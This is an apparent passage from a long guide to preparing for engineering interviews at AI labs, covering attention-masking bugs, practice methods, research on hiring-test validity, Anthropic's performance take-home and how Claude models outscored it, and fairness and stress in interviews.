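Dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, would make both checks unreliable. The second check catches more bugs. For example, if the programmer forgot the mask, every row would still add up to 1, but the earlier outputs would change. The row sums are more useful for finding the faulty line. Neither check would reveal that the programmer forgot to scale the scores, another common step in attention.

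Masking first prevents the bad sums without risking a division by zero. A candidate who notices the sums could instead divide each row by its total, which is mathematically valid and turns [0.25, 0] into [1, 0]. But if a future token's score is so high that the permitted weights round to zero, the code then divides zero by zero.

This kind of bug occurs in real projects. In *Why Attention Fails*, Jahan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) examined 555 faults from 96 projects that use attention, and classed 292 as specific to it. Masking faults, such as masking after the softmax, were the largest group, at 25%. They also treat row sums that differ from 1 as a sign of a masking fault. Nearly two thirds of the 292 faults produced an obvious error, but 21.9% were silent.

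### Take-homes and AI-assisted rounds

asmekal received three take-homes, each meant to take four to six hours, and completed two. The instructions for one stressed code quality and documentation, so after getting acceptable results asmekal spent the remaining time on cleaning up and explaining the work. Interviewers later asked about the choices in it. Candidates should therefore save the last hour for the write-up and note why they rejected the obvious alternatives. Anthropic has released one of its old take-homes, which anyone can use for practice.

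In one of asmekal's AI-assisted interviews, the interviewer asked about a recent favourite project and then told asmekal to build as much of it as possible in the time left. A candidate can rehearse this with their usual AI tool, and should choose a project small enough to get working within an hour.

### Research rounds at safety teams

Interviews for safety roles may include open questions, such as how to test whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. For these research brainstorms, Yong and Joseph advise candidates to restate the problem, say what information they need, propose a concrete first step and admit what they are unsure about. Reciting the right concepts is a weak answer. Candidates should also be ready to defend one or two research directions and to discuss what they would change in their past projects and which experiment they would run next. Interviewers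 may push back to see whether a candidate can tell a good objection from a poor one. But an applicant quoted in Exponent's *Anthropic Machine Learning Engineer Interview Guide* got almost no feedback during a 15-minute brainstorm and couldn't tell whether to continue or change direction, so practising with a partner who stays silent is worthwhile.

### Practising with other people

Many candidates practise coding but not the conversation that goes with it. Bell and colleagues surveyed 131 people preparing for traditional technical interviews and found that 62% did not practise with others and 35% had never done a mock interview. The share of all candidates who have never done one is probably higher, since 127 of the respondents came from Exponent or Pramp, sites that offer interview practice. Fewer than 40% of respondents felt well prepared.

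The researchers also found that people who regularly practised explaining their thinking felt significantly better prepared (p = 0.022), as did people who practised with others (p = 0.026). Those who studied for more hours or solved more LeetCode problems a day did not. This is weak evidence against LeetCode practice, because the survey measured confidence rather than results, and confident people may be more willing to practise in front of someone. Bell and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found a correlation between LeetCode ratings and job offers at top technology companies. Still, someone who has solved 100 problems in silence will probably gain more from explaining the next ten aloud than from solving another 50 alone. This applies only to live rounds, because candidates get no credit for talking in an unattended test.

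Advisers disagree about whether an AI model makes a good practice partner. Before each interview, Sapora described the role, company and interview to a model and asked it to play the interviewer. Its questions overlapped surprisingly often with the real ones. Sapora thought Claude's feedback was generally fair and Gemini's too flattering. Yong and Joseph prefer human partners, because human interviewers behave very differently from AI. Their advice concerns behavioural interviews, which cover teamwork and past conduct, so both views may be right. A model is good for predicting technical questions, but handling interruptions and doubt is better practised with a person.

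asmekal recorded interviews on a phone and replayed them on walks. The recordings revealed misunderstood questions and a great many filler words, about one word in ten in the first interview. California and some other places require everyone's consent to record a private call, so candidates should ask first or record only their practice sessions.

Both Sapora and asmekal recommend interviewing first at companies that matter less to the candidate. Rushing an attempt at Anthropic can mean a long wait for another, since it invites people to reapply after 12 months, or sooner if something important has changed. Rest matters too. asmekal took Anthropic's first test on a weekend morning after a good night's sleep, and finished with 20 minutes to spare. He or she took the live coding round at the end of a long day in an 80-hour working week, and failed it on a problem that should have been easy.

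## Do these interviews predict good work, and are they fair?

No frontier lab appears to have published a comparison of applicants' interview scores with their later job performance. The best evidence comes from research on hiring for other jobs and from one unusually well-documented test at Anthropic. This evidence provides some support for practical tests, but it doesn't show that they work better than LeetCode puzzles.

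### Evidence from other jobs

Personnel psychologists judge a hiring test by its predictive validity, the correlation between test scores and later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. For years the standard reference was a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter, in which work sample tests, where applicants do part of the job, had the highest validity, at 0.54. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that researchers had overestimated the validity of many hiring methods. The same team compared the old and new estimates in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), where the figure for work samples fell to 0.33.

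| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Expected performance of the top 10% of scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and marking for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | +0.74 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | +0.70 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | +0.58 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | +0.54 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | +0.33 |

The last column shows what the correlations mean for an employer that hires only the top 10% of scorers. If scores follow a bell curve, these people average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying that by the validity gives their expected job performance. For a work sample, this is 0.33 × 1.755 = 0.58 standard deviations above the average applicant, or about the 72nd percentile. With the 1998 validity, it would be the 83rd percentile. With a validity of 0.33, about 27% of the people hired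 this way would still do the job worse than the average applicant.

The estimates fell partly because of newer data and partly because earlier reviewers had adjusted too much for range restriction. Range restriction arises because employers see job performance only for the people they hire, whose scores are bunched near the top. This makes a test look weaker than it is. If test scores correlate with job performance at 0.33 among all applicants and a company hires the top 10% of scorers, the correlation among its new employees will be only about 0.14. Researchers therefore adjust such figures upward. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job and had mostly got it by other means, so their scores were much less bunched. Earlier reviewers gave those studies the full adjustment anyway.

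None of this research tested interviews at AI labs, and the validities vary widely around the averages. For structured interviews, the middle 80% runs from 0.18 to 0.66. It is also unclear which row a coding interview belongs in. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a reply to the 2022 findings, points out that interviews and work samples are only formats, which employers can use to measure almost any skill. A staged task looks like a work sample, while Two Sum looks more like a cognitive or job knowledge test. But if every candidate gets the same puzzle and marking scheme, the Two Sum session is also a structured interview, and it could well predict performance better than a realistic debugging session that each interviewer judges by feel.

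Evidence on whether software interviews give consistent results is mixed. *Toward Fixing Bad Practices in Software Engineering Hiring Process*, Behroozi's 2022 dissertation, cites an analysis of more than a thousand practice interviews on interviewing.io in which only about 20% of people performed consistently from one interview to the next. A Google study found that four interviews were enough to predict the company's hiring decision with 86% confidence. Behroozi notes that this shows how many interviews Google needs to reach a decision, but not whether the decision is right.

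### Anthropic's performance take-home

The best-documented test at a frontier lab is for performance engineers, who make AI code run faster on specialised chips. Their work overlaps with a research engineer's but is narrower. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026) describes how he built the test after a Twitter post attracted more promising applicants than Anthropic could interview.

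Hume wanted a problem that resembled the work, needed no narrow expertise and was too deep for even strong candidates to finish. He also wanted it to give candidates many chances to do well, unlike Two Sum, which depends on a single insight. Candidates had four hours in their own editor with nobody watching, and they could use AI, which Anthropic's take-homes usually forbid.

Candidates wrote code for an imaginary AI chip, which Hume simulated in Python. They received a correct but slow program that searched a tree of data one step at a time, and had to make it finish in as few clock cycles as possible. The chip could apply one instruction to several numbers at once, run several instructions in the same cycle and divide work among several cores, but the slow program did none of these. The first version of the test also contained a bug that candidates had to find before they could start. The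 main task was scored by cycle count, so marking it required no judgement.

About 1,000 people completed the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineering team. Hume writes that the test "proved predictive". His main example is an applicant from the first batch who scored far above everyone else, began speeding up code as soon as he arrived, and worked around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch.

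That is encouraging, but it can't show that the test predicts good work. Nobody knows how the hundreds of people Anthropic turned down would have done. A company that attracts strong applicants will make some excellent hires even with a useless test, especially if other interviews follow. Even a comparison among the people hired would understate how well a good test predicts performance, because their scores fall in a narrow range (a problem called range restriction). A better check would compare every hire's score with ratings from managers who hadn't seen it, then correct for range restriction. Anthropic has dozens of such hires, so it could try this, although the estimate would be rough.

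Claude made the first version obsolete. By May 2025, more than half of candidates would have scored higher by handing the task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4 then outscored almost all candidates within the four-hour limit. Hume found the point in the problem where Opus 4 began to struggle and started version two there. He also cut the limit to two hours, because four-hour slots were delaying hiring by weeks.

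Version two lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped after wrongly concluding, as most people do, that the chip's memory speed made further progress impossible. When Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found the trick, and by the two-hour mark it had matched the best human score, which was set by someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

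Hume first tried a harder problem from his own work at Anthropic, but Opus 4.5 solved that too, probably because engineers have written so much about similar problems. He then gave up on realism, which he wrote "may be a luxury we no longer have", though he was sad to lose the original. Version three is a set of puzzles, inspired by Zachtronics programming games, in which candidates write the shortest possible programs in a tiny, strange instruction set. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried.

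A company that had built one of the most realistic tests in the industry later replaced it with puzzles. Unlike LeetCode puzzles, these have no standard solutions to memorise, and they require candidates to decide whether to build their own debugging tools. Hume reports that early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work, but that doesn't show that the scores predict later performance. The new test may also favour people who enjoy puzzle games.

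Anthropic released the original test because people with unlimited time could still beat Claude. Opus 4.5's best result was 1,363 cycles, and *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026) reports a blogger's result of 1,218 in February 2026. Claude Fable 5 has since beaten both, reaching 999 cycles in a four-hour run listed in Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, which accompanies a community leaderboard. The same page lists a three-hour run in which Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1,378, slightly worse than Opus 4.5's best. Each newer model's result comes from a single run, and the models may have learned from solutions posted online. Both runs used the old test, so they don't show whether a current model can solve the puzzles that replaced it.

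### Should employers drop coding interviews?

Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at Anthropic, stopped giving coding interviews in October 2026. In *Hunger beats tenure* (Rieseberg, 2026), he writes that they used to be a "weak but useful predictor" of success on his teams. Now that Claude is better than people at small coding challenges, he sees as little point in them as in a quiz on assembly, a low-level language that few programmers still write by hand. He also says his most effective colleagues succeed regardless of how good they are at such tests.

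Rieseberg's last observation has the same weakness as Hume's, because he is comparing people Anthropic had already hired, most of them presumably through coding interviews. If nearly everyone on a team codes well, differences in coding skill may explain little of who succeeds there, but coding skill could still matter a great deal among applicants. Coding skill may also matter in a different way now, because people who write good code are probably better at noticing when Claude's code is wrong. Still, Rieseberg works with these engineers every day, so his claim that the job has changed deserves more weight than his claim about the test.

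TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) reports that the manager had not settled on a replacement for coding interviews and was looking through résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that showed taste, empathy and principled thinking. The change applies only to his team, so applicants to other Anthropic teams should still expect a coding round.

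Jane Street, a trading firm known for hard interviews, has kept most of its coding rounds and still bans AI from them. Most of its engineers use AI every day, according to the firm's *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*, published in November 2026. In the summer, the firm began trying new rounds with student applicants, covering software design, checking whether code is correct, and writing code with AI. But it believes it can recognise good instincts for building software without giving the candidate an AI model.

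Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, disagrees with both approaches. She replied to Rieseberg that she would rather watch candidates work with coding agents because she learns more about their coding skills that way. Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* says the company changed its interviews because its engineers now spend most of their day directing agents.

Hume had considered letting candidates use Claude and requiring them to do much better than it could alone. But people spent about half of his two-hour test understanding the task, and by then Claude had already started improving the code. A candidate trying to direct it would always be behind, and the best strategy might be just to watch. Canva's *Yes you can use AI in our interviews* describes one way to avoid this. Candidates get vague problems that a single prompt can't solve, such as building a control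 system for take-offs and landings at a busy airport, and have to decide what to build. Answers to such problems are harder to mark consistently than a cycle count, though, and Canva's account doesn't show that they predict performance.

Making a coding test realistic doesn't protect it from AI. In April 2026, GitLab's *AI-Native Hiring Working Group* set out to replace a test in which candidates review and fix a proposed code change, a normal part of an engineer's job. AI assistants could already find 90–99% of the common problems in such code.

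### Stress and being watched

In an experiment first published in 2020, Behroozi and three co-authors tested whether being watched makes candidates perform worse. They randomly assigned computer science students to solve a problem on a whiteboard either alone or while thinking aloud in front of an experimenter. The problem, which also appears on LeetCode, was to find the longest stretch of a string with no repeated characters. Everyone had 30 minutes, and correctness mattered more than speed.

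Of the 26 watched students, 61.5% failed, compared with 36.3% of the 22 who worked alone. The median watched student passed one of the three test cases, while the median student working alone passed all three (p = 0.038). The watched students also reported more frustration and stress. All four women who worked alone solved the problem, and none of the five who were watched did. The researchers compared the women's results only after the experiment, and one of them cautions in NC State's *Tech Sector Job Interviews Assess Anxiety, Not Software Skills* that firm conclusions would need a larger sample.

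The press release's title overstates the finding. The experiment shows that people score lower when they are watched while thinking aloud, but not that interviews fail to measure skill. If being watched lowered everyone's score by the same amount, the best candidates would still score highest. Interviews become unfair when some good programmers lose much more than others. The eye-tracking data suggest that this happens, because some watched students showed no more mental strain than those working alone. But no student took both versions of the test, so the experiment didn't measure how much each one lost. The students who worked alone also didn't have to think aloud, so the experiment can't separate the effect of talking from that of being watched.

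Employers have a reason to want candidates to think aloud, since engineers explain their work to colleagues. Jane Street, for example, wants to see how candidates communicate. Interviewers could learn much of this by letting candidates work alone and then explain their solution, as Behroozi recommends. In a follow-up, Behroozi, Parnin and Brown (2022) studied another compromise, in which candidates think aloud while recording their screen, with no interviewer present.

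Practical interviews don't avoid this problem, because the stress came from the interview conditions, which are the same when a candidate debugs code in front of an engineer. Anthropic's unattended first test and Hume's take-home remove the observer, but candidates then have nobody to ask when they misunderstand the task. One participant in the experiment's private group withdrew for that reason. Employers are also returning to supervised tests because they fear AI cheating. TechSpot reports an October 2026 ZipRecruiter survey in which about 70% of respondents had moved skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions.

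### Time, coaching and access

Applicants with children or a demanding job may not have time for Sapora's 50-hour programme of LeetCode practice. Behroozi, quoted by NC State, says the interview system gives a particularly large advantage to people who can focus solely on preparing. Practical tests reduce the need to study algorithms but can add unpaid hours, although METR pays applicants for its take-homes. Many of Hume's candidates chose to work past the four-hour limit because they were enjoying it, which is harder for people with little free time.

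Sackett and colleagues see an advantage in tests that people can practise for, because employers can tell unsuccessful applicants how to improve. Such advice is much harder to give about cognitive ability.

Software engineers believe interviews have become more burdensome. In the survey that Romaniuk published in September 2026 with his analysis of interview questions, 911 people rated hiring in four periods since 2005. Between 2005–2010 and 2023–2026, their average rating for psychological and time burden rose from 2.78 to 8.05 out of 10, and the average number of interview rounds rose from 2.5 to 4.6. They thought the gap between interviews and real work was widest in 2018–2022 and had narrowed since, while the burden kept rising, so more realistic interviews may not feel any easier.

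The survey measured respondents' perceptions, not what employers did. Romaniuk recruited volunteers on Reddit and LinkedIn in 2026, didn't check their employment, and didn't require them to have interviewed in every period. All 911 respondents gave identical answers to the four questions about the gap within each period, which is odd enough to make those results doubtful. The survey has no data on who got jobs or how well they performed.

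Candidates can pay for inside knowledge from the Anthropic engineer who coaches through interviewing.io, who can point out mistakes that a candidate practising alone would miss. Anthropic's released take-home and CodeSignal's sample task are free and reduce this advantage a little, although neither comes with feedback. A fixed test also prevents interviewers from giving easier problems to candidates they prefer, which NC State warns may happen.

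People who already write machine learning code at work, as asmekal did, have a similar advantage. Sackett and colleagues note that work samples generally don't suit entry-level jobs in which people learn the skills after they are hired. Hume tried to avoid favoring people with machine learning experience by choosing a problem outside deep learning. His chip was a Python program, so candidates didn't need expensive hardware, and several of his team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate study. A good score apparently gave Anthropic the confidence to hire people it would not have hired on their résumés alone.

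Those hires show that the test helped some newcomers get jobs, but not how many. *A proposal* (2026), an essay on the blog Seldo.com, cites an Anthropic figure that juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of the company's engineering hires since 2025. Letting candidates use AI also gives a new advantage to people with more practice or access to better models. Jane Street tells applicants that they don't need a polished way of working with AI agents.

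### Bias in tests and in their replacements

Practical tests can also widen gaps between groups, so employers can't assume that a test is fair because it resembles the job. Sackett and colleagues report that Black applicants score on average 0.67 standard deviations below White applicants on work sample tests, compared with 0.79 on cognitive tests and 0.23 in structured interviews. If scores follow bell curves of equal width and an employer sets a pass mark that 10% of White applicants reach, about 2.5% of Black applicants would pass the work sample and 6.5% would pass the structured interview. These averages cover many occupations, and some of the underlying studies did not test applicants. A gap alone also doesn't show whether a test measures people inaccurately or reflects unequal access to training.

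Dropping tests could make matters worse. *A proposal* argues that "hunger" sounds like a code word for youth, that nobody can define "taste", and that employers without a good test tend to rely on elite university credentials or a free-flowing chat. Such unstructured interviews have a validity of only 0.19 in the revised estimates. Rieseberg does want to help engineers without status or connections, and their working prototypes might impress a manager who would have ignored their résumés. But a portfolio takes free time to build, and a manager who judges it by taste may prefer people with similar taste.

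The essay's alternative is to give every candidate the same interview, with one AI model playing a customer and another helping to build the product. The candidate has to work out what the customer really needs. Nobody appears to have tested whether this predicts performance. Employers could similarly make portfolio reviews fairer by asking every applicant the same questions about their work and scoring the answers against standards agreed beforehand.
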